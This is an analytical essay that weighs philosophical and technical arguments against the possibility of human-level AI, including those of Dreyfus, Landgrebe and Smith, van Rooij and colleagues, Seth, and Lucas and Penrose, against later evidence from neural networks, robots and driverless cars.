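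Highfield relies on work by Peter Coveney, Bruce Boghosian and Hongyan Wang on the generalised Bernoulli map, a simple chaotic process. It takes a number between zero and one, multiplies it by a constant greater than one, keeps the part after the decimal point, and repeats. With a multiplier of 2, the number 0.8125 becomes 0.625, then 0.25, then 0.5, then 0, where it stays. In binary, 0.8125 is 0.1101, and each doubling moves the digits one place to the left and drops the first. A computer stores only a fixed number of binary digits, so repeated doubling always uses them up and ends at zero, usually within a few dozen steps. Almost every real number has digits that go on forever without a pattern, so the true process never settles.

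As Highfield says, extra precision does not fix this, because each additional digit delays the failure by only one step. For more typical multipliers, the simulation can look plausible and still contain significant errors. People who simulate turbulent fluids or molecules have good reason to worry about these results.

But in the case of doubling, the program can easily avoid this by adding a random binary digit at the right-hand end each time it drops one from the left. The sequence then never gets stuck at zero, and it behaves exactly like the sequence from a starting number chosen at random. It will not match the sequence from any particular number chosen in advance, a limitation Turing also accepted in his example of π.

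That trade is acceptable for an intelligent machine because brains do not follow an exact course either. Molecules jostle every nerve cell at random. If the brain is chaotic, two perfect copies of one person would soon have different thoughts. Neither would be less intelligent, just as Lorenz's second run still simulated weather after it diverged from the first.

Digital errors would be a serious problem if they made a machine behave in the wrong kind of way, as they do in the doubling example. Experience with neural networks suggests that this is not a general danger. Developers successfully train large models with 8-bit numbers, which have only 256 possible values, while the 32-bit numbers that Highfield considers too coarse for chaos have about four billion. How well a machine performs cannot settle whether consciousness depends on continuous processes.

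### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, the critics who compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine, made their full case in a book that had a second edition in 2025. The argument that opens Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, has these steps:

1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (roughly, the brain and nervous system) in software.
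3. Emulating a system in software requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build a model of this sort for a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore an AGI is impossible.

A complex system, in their sense, has many interacting parts, and its behaviour can depend on its distant past. Averages over time and place lose essential information about it. Conversation is one of their main examples. What someone says today may depend on a quarrel ten years ago, and last year's conversations are not a representative sample of next year's.

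Landgrebe and Smith distinguish technical impossibility, which depends on present technology, from physical impossibility, which would break a law of physics. They mainly argue for a third kind, mathematical impossibility, where no hardware or software could provide a solution, even with more memory and faster processors. They extend the claim to animal intelligence, saying that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow.

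The fourth step needs the proof that Rapaport could not find. The book supports this step mainly with examples of projects that failed or would fail with known methods. Landgrebe and Smith concede that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but argue that the advance needed would have to be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that leading scientists, including the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, thought it would never happen. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and observes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He also notes that the textbook the book relies on for its account of complex systems describes them as "algorithmic".

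The demand for prediction in the third step is harder still to justify. Landgrebe and Smith count steam engines and computers among complex systems, and Rapaport points out that people build both without being able to analyse them perfectly. People also manage their lives with incomplete models of the world. They misunderstand puns, respond badly in emergencies and crash cars, so a machine that sometimes did the same could still be as capable as they are. Human intelligence also varies from person to person, so a machine only has to fall within the human range, not copy a particular brain.

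Landgrebe and Smith argue that an approximate model would not be enough because its results will "deviate exponentially from reality", which is the problem of chaos again. This is a strong objection to predicting what one person will say next March, but a much weaker one to building a machine that acts, because such a machine keeps receiving new information. A driver cannot predict the exact path of her car over the next hour, but she can still steer it because she watches the road and corrects each small error before it grows.

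Evidence since the book came out has counted against the second step, that emulation is the only way. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. Landgrebe and Smith argued that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Developers have since trained language models on text, without a predictive model of anyone's nervous system. Even Highfield, who denies that these models have minds, writes that they "appear to have sailed through" the imitation game. Emulation is therefore unnecessary for much conversation and for the paid projects that agents now complete. The conclusion about the full range of human abilities is still untested.

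### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith did not offer a formal proof, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) did in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, and therefore that a program for it exists, but they claim to prove that nobody can find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They conclude that a human-like AI is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, and they call the systems companies build in the meantime "decoys".

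Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. For n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. For n = 310, the slower method would take more steps than the number of bits Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could process. A proof of intractability rules out every fast method, including any not yet invented.

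Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution of situations and the behaviours people show in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, present or future. Each situation is a string of n bits. She has to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that responds to situations in a human-like way.

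Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard for success very low. If 5 out of 1,000 possible responses to a situation would be human-like, random guessing succeeds 0.5% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program only has to beat guessing by a margin that does not become negligible as n grows, and her method only has to find such a program with a probability that also stays non-negligible. They reason that real engineers have worse data and higher standards, so their task must be at least as hard.

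The proof works by contradiction. It uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. The task is to decide, from pairs of inputs and outputs, whether a short, efficient program predicts every output from its input or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could treat the inputs as situations and the outputs as behaviours, run the method several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh pairs. A perfect program must exist if any of them did clearly better than chance, and almost certainly does not exist if none did. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so her fast method cannot exist. Like most results of this kind, the proof depends on a widely believed but unproven assumption,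 roughly that the problems in the NP family have no fast solutions.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out a gap between this proof and the claim about people. The contradiction arises only if Dr Ingenia's method works on the Perfect-vs-Chance pairs, which can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. They might come from a cryptographic hash function, for instance, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it from the output. Human behaviour is much more orderly. A record of people playing chess consists almost entirely of legal moves, and photographs have regular structure at every scale. A method could learn human behaviour well but fail completely on scrambled data, and then there would be no contradiction.

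If the proof established its headline claim, it would also show that tasks computers already do are intractable. Guerzhoy notes that nothing in it depends on the behaviour being human, so "image recognition in ImageNet" could replace "AGI" throughout. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which neural networks learned to classify in 2012. The proof would also make it intractable to learn to tell whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium grey, which a beginner could program in minutes.

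Dr Ingenia has better data than any real engineer, but her method must also succeed on every distribution, which no real engineer's method has to do. Her problem is therefore not an easier version of the real one. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) contains a simple theorem about such demands. One possible mixture of tasks contains only the system's worst task, so a system that has to do well under every mixture is guaranteed only its score on that task, a standard by which no person would count as intelligent.

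Van Rooij and colleagues could defend their proof by pointing to their assumption that people can carry out any computation with pen and paper. If so, human behaviour might include examples as hard to learn as anything in Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy doubts that this repairs the proof. Learning becomes easier if the data include the intermediate steps that people write down, and if somebody deliberately removes those steps, the problem may become impossible but uninteresting, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms in practice rather than a limited stock of known ones. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved human behaviour unlearnable, but he does not claim to have proved it learnable. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original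 proof.

In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) restates the theorem as showing that such systems cannot learn some efficiently sampled data, a kind of result computer scientists had known since the 1980s. He also argues from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language, so if producing them is intractable, either the usual assumption about NP is wrong or an exponentially unlikely event took place. This argument is weaker than his objection to the proof because, as he acknowledges, a selection effect might explain the unlikely event, since only planets where it happened would have observers.

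Language models are more direct evidence, because they learn a form of human behaviour from examples. When a model predicts the next word of a text it has never seen, it chooses among tens of thousands of candidates and does vastly better than chance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns how difficulty grows with n and allows success at any particular size. But it counts against the further claim by van Rooij and colleagues that present systems fail to capture human behaviour "even approximately". They reply that critical tests always expose differences between these systems and people. Often they do, but a program with many inhuman faults can still be far better than guessing, which was the only standard Dr Ingenia had to meet. Their forecast for the next few decades could still come true, but the theorem is no reason to expect it.

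## Dreyfus and the arguments from bodies and living things

Hubert Dreyfus used Bremermann's limit only as a supporting point. His main argument was that human intelligence depends on having a body with needs and on growing up in a culture, and that nobody can turn all this into facts and rules for a computer. In *What Computers Can't Do*, he complained that AI researchers had inherited the view, going back to Plato, that the body gets in the way of reason. Later authors have extended the argument to machines in general, which they say do not live in the world as people do or are not alive at all.

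### The programme Dreyfus attacked

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell worked on symbolic AI, in which a program stores facts about the world as symbols and applies explicit rules to them.

Newell and Simon illustrated the approach with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The present situation differs from the goal in distance. A car reduces distance, but the parent's car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone. Their General Problem Solver worked the same way, repeatedly looking for a step that would bring the situation closer to the goal.

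Such programs did well on puzzles and simple logic, and then progress slowed. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) compared the researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. His later book criticised two kinds of research. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, cognitive simulation copied the methods people use, while AI in the narrower sense aimed at intelligent behaviour by any method that worked.

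Dreyfus did not think all machine intelligence was impossible. In 1965 he wrote that major progress in the hardest areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain. In 1972 he accepted that an artificial nervous system would be intelligent if it was enough like a human one and had sense organs and a body, though he thought nobody could yet build one. He also left open whether a computer could start out like a child and learn.

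Dreyfus's stated conclusion was still broader than his argument supported. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, quotes a passage in which Dreyfus says that intelligent behaviour is impossible for digital computers in particular. Nearly all of Dreyfus's reasons concern programs built from explicit facts and rules, but a digital computer can run other kinds of program. The neural networks of 2026 are very different from the programs he had studied, but they run on digital chips, so their abilities count against his conclusion.

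### The four assumptions

In the 1965 paper, Dreyfus attributed AI researchers' optimism to a single mistaken belief, that all thinking consists of separate, precisely defined operations. In the 1972 book, he divided this belief into four assumptions.

The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with nerve cells as switches. Dreyfus objected that although a nerve pulse may be all-or-nothing, the information lies in the rate of pulses, which varies continuously. He was largely right about the brain, but his objection does little to show what digital machines cannot do, because they can closely approximate a continuous process, as Turing had argued in 1950.

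According to the psychological assumption, people think by following rules like those in a program, perhaps unconsciously. Newell and Simon had tested this by asking people to think aloud while solving logic problems and comparing their words with the steps of a program, the General Problem Solver. Dreyfus concentrated on the mismatches. For example, one person decided that he should have applied a rule to only one side of an expression and went back to correct it, which the program could not do.

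He made a similar point about a chess player who noticed that an opponent's rook was undefended and only then started working through possible moves. Newell and Simon themselves thought that players consider fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus argued that the player's awareness of the rest of the board, at the edge of attention, had made that area look promising, and that the player had not found the rook by checking the pieces one by one. This is a plausible account of how people play, but it doesn't show that a machine has to play the same way.

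The weaker, epistemological assumption is that somebody could write rules that describe people's behaviour, and a computer could use those rules to reproduce it, even if people don't follow rules themselves. For example, a cyclist stays upright by steering along curves that are gentler at higher speeds. A physicist can write this as a formula, though few cyclists know it.

Dreyfus replied that rules of this kind lead to an infinite regress. The significance of a knife depends on whether it is in a kitchen, an operating theatre or a fight, so a program needs a rule for recognising the setting. But the clues to the setting also need interpreting, which takes further rules. This was his best objection, and it identified a real difficulty for symbolic AI. A neural network avoids the regress because its rules are only arithmetic, which needs no interpretation. A language model processes the word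 "knife" together with the words around it, and training has adjusted billions of numbers so that the context affects the result, without anyone having to write a rule for each setting.

The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense by itself. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, estimated that a machine would need about 100,000 facts to behave sensibly in ordinary situations and a million for great intelligence, and he told doubters to multiply these figures by ten. Dreyfus answered that even understanding a chair involves knowing how human bodies bend, why people get tired and what furniture is for, and that each of these involves further knowledge.

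The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tested the idea at length in his Cyc project, which began in 1984. Cyc collected more than twenty million facts and rules, about twice Minsky's upper figure, but did not produce general common sense. This is good evidence for Dreyfus, though it doesn't prove that fifty million would also fail.

### How the predictions turned out

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities by how well he thought digital computers could handle them. He expected computers to manage rote tasks and simple formal ones, such as noughts and crosses, but to make little headway with complex formal tasks such as chess. For everyday activities that require people to judge what matters, he listed the suitable kind of program as "None".

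| Activity | Dreyfus's view in 1965 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Possible only to a small extent | Wrong: a computer beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Proving theorems that no mechanical procedure can settle | Possible only to a small extent | Wrong: AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades |
| Translating natural language | No suitable program | Wrong for everyday text |
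| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | No suitable program | Wrong: neural networks do this routinely |
| Common sense in open-ended situations | No suitable program | Right about symbolic AI; neural networks have a good deal of it, unevenly |

Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Two years later Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. A computing newsletter printed the game with his sentence as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

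That defence is fair, because the sentence was in the present tense, but the same paper concluded that computers were close to the limit of what they could do. In his 1972 book he admitted the defeat, called himself a rank amateur, and wrote that Mac Hack seemed to have stopped improving, as one would expect from the limitations of digital computers. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 refuted that expectation.

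Deep Blue won mainly by examining an enormous number of positions, a method Dreyfus had considered inferior to the way people play. Later programs came closer to his description of human players. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and used a neural network to estimate which moves were promising before examining them. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as the conventional program it defeated. Dreyfus may have been right that good players depend on a sense of the whole board, but digital computers can acquire something that serves the same purpose.

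His verdict on translation agreed with expert opinion at the time. The linguist and computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, called the outlook "grim" in 1963. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation. Dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules never produced reliable translations of ordinary text, but neural networks trained on large numbers of translated sentences eventually did, and hundreds of millions of people now use them.

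Dreyfus accepted that a computer might read a typed page, but not that it could recognise things as varied as handwriting or faces. By 2015 the best neural networks classified the photographs in ImageNet with fewer mistakes than a person who had practised the task.

Common sense is harder to score because no single test captures it. One test uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where a reader needs to know something about objects to tell what "it" refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) reports that language models were answering more than 90% of such questions correctly by 2019. Dreyfus meant much more by common sense than success on single sentences, but he had singled out resolving ambiguous language as the most striking example of what computers could not do.

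Over the first twenty years, Dreyfus was a better forecaster than the researchers he criticised. No computer came close to the world chess championship by 1967, and Simon's first prediction took forty years to come true. Dreyfus went wrong when he treated his correct judgment about the methods of the day as evidence about what all digital computers could do.

### Papert's reply

Papert circulated his reply as an MIT memo with the subtitle "A Budget of Fallacies". His most important charge was that Dreyfus saw one method fail and concluded that no method could succeed. For example, Dreyfus had argued that computers take too long to find one item in an enormous list. Papert pointed out that this assumes the computer checks every item in turn, as if the only way to find a telephone number were to read the whole directory. Alphabetical order already solves that problem, and programmers had faster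 methods.

Dreyfus also ignored numbers. He thought computers could play checkers well because they could examine every possibility up to twenty moves ahead. Papert gives seven as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a position. Looking twenty moves ahead would then mean examining 7^20, or about 8 × 10^16, sequences, which would take about 2,500 years at a millionth of a second each. The program that played good checkers must have been doing something else, so exhaustive search could not be what separated checkers from chess. Papert also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from very small ones, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity might do.

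Some of Dreyfus's arguments set a standard that people do not meet either. He observed that someone betting on a horse race might need to know that a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. He argued that a machine cannot check an unlimited number of such facts, so it must leave some out and will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert answered that every person who bets on horses has the same weakness.

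Papert then distinguished four kinds of possible barrier to an intelligent robot. Some things are impossible for any finite machine. Others are impossible only until somebody works out the theory, until somebody pays for the work, or until enough capable people do it. Papert thought Dreyfus had mistaken shortages of money and people for a barrier of the first kind. The distinction is still useful because someone can identify a real obstacle and still be wrong about how permanent it is.

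Papert's diagnosis was only partly right. He believed intelligence comes from a large body of knowledge and well-defined operations on it, so that progress depended mostly on effort and funding. Symbolic AI received plenty of both over the next two decades but still did not acquire common sense. He also dismissed people as romantics for expecting intelligence to emerge from randomly connected or self-organising machines. The networks that eventually worked start with random connection strengths and adjust them through training, so the romantics had the better idea, though it needed far more computing power than anyone had in 1968.

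### What the Dreyfus brothers said about neural networks

Hubert Dreyfus returned to the subject in 1988 with *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, written with his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research. The paper describes two rival research programmes from the 1950s. Newell and Simon tried to represent the world in symbols. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt tried to imitate networks of nerve cells that learn from examples, using devices he called perceptrons.

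By 1970 the symbolic programme had almost all the funding. Dreyfus and Dreyfus attribute this partly to a 1969 book by Minsky and Papert, who proved that perceptrons with one layer needed absurdly large resources to compute certain simple functions, such as whether the number of lit points in a picture is odd or even. The proofs did not apply to networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert admitted that the question was still open for those networks, but wrote that they intuitively judged the extension to more layers to be "sterile".

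By the 1980s symbolic AI had run into the problem Dreyfus had predicted. Minsky, who had expected the problem of AI to be more or less solved within a generation, now described it as one of the hardest in science. Terry Winograd, whose program could follow typed commands about a small world of toy blocks, found no way to extend it to everyday life. He lost faith in AI and taught the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, one of Dreyfus's main influences, to computer science students at Stanford.

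The brothers were not neutral judges of Hubert's work, but others reached a similar view. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote in 1993 that time had confirmed some of his comments, and Stuart Armstrong and colleagues gave him considerable credit in their 2014 review of famous AI predictions. He deserves that credit for his criticism of symbolic AI, but not for his claims about every digital computer.

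Dreyfus and Dreyfus were more open to neural networks, which did not require anyone to write a theory of everyday life, but they wrote that the approach might only be getting "a deserved chance to fail". They worried mainly about generalisation. A network trained on examples has to treat new cases as the same type as old ones, but any set of examples fits many different types. Intelligence tests that ask for the next number in a sequence have the same problem, since more than one answer is logically possible and people rely on a shared sense of which is reasonable.

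They argued that if a designer builds in restrictions to make a network generalise in the intended way, the intelligence belongs to the designer, and the network will not adapt to new situations. A network that learned to generalise like a person might need a size and structure similar to the brain's. It might also need human desires and emotions, and a body that could be injured.

Large language models have since overcome much of this objection. Their designers don't specify which cases count as similar. The models learn this from an immense amount of text, in which people have already sorted the world according to their own needs and interests. A defender of Dreyfus can fairly reply that the models still depend on human embodiment, because everyone who wrote the text had a body. But that reply concedes that the learner doesn't need a body of its own, at least for the many abilities that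 people show in writing.

### Tacit knowledge and uses nobody listed

In 2020 the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland revived Dreyfus's argument in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized*. The argument starts from tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. For instance, most people can recognise a friend's face but cannot say how. If programmers have to state everything a computer knows, the computer can never have such knowledge.

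Fjelland acknowledged that machine learning seemed to make the argument obsolete, since a network can learn to recognise faces without anyone explaining how. He replied that machine learning had succeeded only at narrow tasks, and that general intelligence was impossible in principle because computers are not in the world, in the sense that they do not grow up, belong to a culture or act for purposes of their own. He doubted that a computer could pass even the computer scientist Judea Pearl's reduced form of Turing's test, which is limited to questions about cause and effect.

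Later evidence has gone against both of Fjelland's checkable claims. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 correctly answered 92% of a set of questions about what would have happened if something had been different. They also found unpredictable failures, so the result is less impressive than the percentage suggests. The systems of 2026 are not narrow in Fjelland's sense either, since a single general-purpose model completed many different kinds of freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. His claim about the full range of human abilities remains untested, but "computers are not in the world" has been a poor guide to which tasks they can do.

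Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman gave a more technical argument in 2022 in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. It concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that a situation presents to a creature with goals. A screwdriver drives screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, hold a door ajar or prop up a tomato plant. They argue roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence requires finding and exploiting new affordances.
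2. Nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance or deduce them from its description.
3. An algorithm can only deal with possibilities that somebody has defined in advance.
4. Organisms can find new affordances because they maintain themselves and so have goals of their own.
5. Therefore no algorithm can have general intelligence.

The second step is very plausible, but the third does not follow from it. A program can produce results that nobody has listed. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, yet it writes sentences that no one has written before, including some that propose new uses for a screwdriver. Koivisto and Grassini (2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas scored higher for originality on average, though the best human ideas matched or beat them.

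Programs have also discovered new uses for objects while trying to get something done, which is harder than naming a use. In 2019 OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world with ramps and movable boxes. The hiders learned to build shelters and lock the ramps away. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the walls, which the designers had not anticipated. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could correctly object that the simulation fixed every possible movement beforehand, but the laws of physics also restrict what an animal can do with a stone, and people still call it a discovery when a crow finds a new way to use one.

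The point about goals is stronger. Current agents work on tasks people give them, and they do not starve if they fail. If general intelligence is defined as choosing ultimate goals the way a living thing does, these systems may well lack it. But a machine that lacks it in that sense could still do the full range of human intellectual work, because most of that work is solving problems somebody else has set.

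### Evidence from robots and driverless cars

Language models are strong evidence that a machine doesn't need a body to become intelligent at many intellectual tasks. A machine trivially needs a body for physical work, and the evidence from robots mainly concerns how well a computer can control one.

Dreyfus expected the control problem to be very hard. In 1967 he noted that MIT's robot took minutes to pick up a block, and thought the outlook for one that could play table tennis was "not very promising". Papert replied that the delay came from a slow electronic eye, which the researchers had chosen because it made experiments easier. They cut the time tenfold before Dreyfus's article was in print, and the same robot later caught a ball thrown to it.

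Table tennis against people took much longer. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that a robot arm had won 13 of 29 matches. It beat all the beginners and about half of the intermediate players, and lost to all the advanced ones. It reached this level without a childhood or any pain from losing. But robots are still much less capable than people at general physical work, and AI models still fail at many robot tasks even in simulation. Dreyfus was therefore right that everyday physical skill would be harder for machines than logic, and this difference has lasted sixty years.

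Driverless cars are a better test because they work among people, in situations no programmer has listed. In 1972 Dreyfus cited crossing a busy street as an example of something nobody expected of an intelligent machine. Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The comparison is Waymo's own, and it covers only the places where Waymo operates.

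The cars also make mistakes that few people would make. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them still without a fix, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

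The freeway incidents are the kind of failure Dreyfus had in mind. A human driver who sees a row of police cars blocking the lanes understands at once that someone wants the traffic to stop. A car that treats them as obstacles has not understood this. But the safety figures show that a machine can have such gaps and still be a safer driver overall, because it doesn't get tired, drunk or distracted. The freeway suspension limits where the cars can operate in late 2026, but it doesn't show that a driver needs a living body, since Waymo's cars already do most of the job without one.

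### The claim that consciousness needs life

The most careful recent version of the biological argument is about consciousness. In a January 2026 essay, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that consciousness probably depends on being alive. In his view, a brain's most basic task is to keep the body within the narrow conditions it needs to survive, which it does by constantly predicting the body's internal state. Emotions and the sense of self arise from this regulation. Unlike software, which can move unchanged from one computer to another, what a brain does can't, on his account, be separated from its cells.

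If Seth is right, simulating a brain would not produce experience, just as simulating a storm does not make anything wet. He also warns that people readily assume intelligence and consciousness go together because they do in humans. Seth returned to the subject in *Nature* in October 2026 with the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. Block and Tononi have long doubted, for different reasons, that running the right program is enough to make a machine conscious. Tononi's theory ties consciousness to the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a system, whether or not that system is alive.

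The comparison with a storm applies to experience but not to performance. A simulated storm gets nothing wet, but a simulated calculation still gives a real answer, and a translation is equally useful whether or not the translator felt anything. Seth's view therefore gives forecasters no reason to expect human-level AI to arrive later, though if correct it would matter a great deal for how people ought to treat such machines. The arrival of human-level AI would not refute him unless somebody first showed that some part of the work requires consciousness.

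## Gödel's theorem and the claim that understanding cannot be computed

Seth's view would allow a machine to do everything people do without experiencing any of it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that what machines can do is limited too, because mathematicians can establish truths that no computer program can. They argued that this follows from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

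### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are precise enough for a computer to check any derivation. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove every truth about whole numbers.

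Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that a given system F cannot prove. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that checking a proof becomes a calculation with whole numbers. "No number is the code of a proof in F of formula number g" is then a statement of arithmetic, and Gödel chose g to be that statement's own code number. The statement is called F's Gödel sentence, or G(F), and amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence".

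Suppose F proved G(F). F could then also prove, by calculation, that this proof exists. That contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove G(F), and since this is what G(F) states, G(F) is true. As Wrigley points out in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, adding G(F) to the axioms does not complete the system, because the larger system has its own Gödel sentence.

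F must be consistent for G(F) to be true, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, which is then false. Ordinary arithmetic is enough to prove that G(F) is true if and only if F is consistent. A consistent F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem. It also follows that knowing that G(F) is true requires knowing that F is consistent.

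### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas published the argument in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose a computer program could reproduce a mathematician's reasoning. Then some formal system F proves exactly what she can prove.
2. Her reasoning is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove G(F).
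4. The mathematician can see that G(F) is true.
5. She can therefore establish something that F cannot, so she is not F.
6. The same reasoning works for every other formal system, so no program can reproduce her reasoning.

Penrose also gave a version about programs. Suppose a program A tries to show that other programs run forever, and stops only when it has succeeded. Number all the programs that take a single number as input, and let A(q, n) be A's attempt to show that program q never stops on input n. Running A on the pair (n, n) requires only one number, so this procedure is itself on the list, say as program k. Running program k on input k is therefore the same computation as A(k, k). If it stopped, A would have shown that it never stops, which is a contradiction, so it runs forever. A person can follow this reasoning, but A can never show that the computation runs forever. However,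 the person must assume that A never makes a mistake.

Gödel was more cautious. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, Feferman quotes a 1951 lecture in which Gödel concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations are absolutely unsolvable. Choosing the first option means assuming that mathematicians could in principle solve every such problem.

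Penrose turned Lucas's conclusion about minds into a claim about physics, because he believes that the brain works entirely by physical law. In *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law*, the summary of a talk, Penrose (2019) accepts that computers can simulate a huge range of physical processes very precisely, such as gravitational waves from colliding black holes. If understanding is non-computable, meaning no program can calculate it however long it runs, then the brain must use some physical process that computers cannot simulate. He looks for this process in how gravity affects quantum systems.

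Unlike the arguments about energy or chips, this one implies that adding more computing hardware would not help. Its premise is that understanding requires non-computable physics, which digital computers do not use. A quantum computer would not help either, since an ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, though sometimes far more slowly. The argument still allows for an artificial device that exploits the new physics.

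### Whether people can know that they are consistent

Alan Turing had answered the argument eleven years before Lucas published it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he agreed that every machine has questions it cannot answer correctly, but objected that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. People also often give wrong answers. And a person who answers a question that one machine cannot has beaten only that machine, because another machine could answer it.

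The history of logic supports Turing on fallibility. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be truths of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

Penrose answers that such mistakes don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them and their underlying competence is sound, meaning that everything it establishes is true. The philosopher David Chalmers accepts this in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). He argues that if people could see the truth of Gödel sentences only because they were unsound, no sound system could duplicate that part of their arithmetic, and he finds that implausible. He asks instead how the mathematician could know that F is consistent.

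Any sound F can prove the conditional statement "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true", but it can't prove that F is consistent. Likewise, a person looking at a program as complicated as a human brain could see that the program's Gödel sentence is true if the program is consistent, but she would have no way of telling whether the program is consistent. Step 4 of the argument, that she can see the truth of G(F), then has no support.

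Penrose replied that a mathematician could check F, the formal system meant to capture her reasoning, piece by piece, since its axioms would be obvious truths and its rules ones she already accepts. Chalmers objected that F might be a simulation of a whole brain or a neural network, which has no recognisable axioms. Logicians can convert any such program into an equivalent system of axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program. For example, nobody can read through a language model's billions of parameters and certify that it will never assert a falsehood.

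She might instead learn from brain scientists that F describes her own reasoning, and infer that F is sound because she is. But then she would be using information from outside F, and F plus that information can consistently prove things that F alone cannot.

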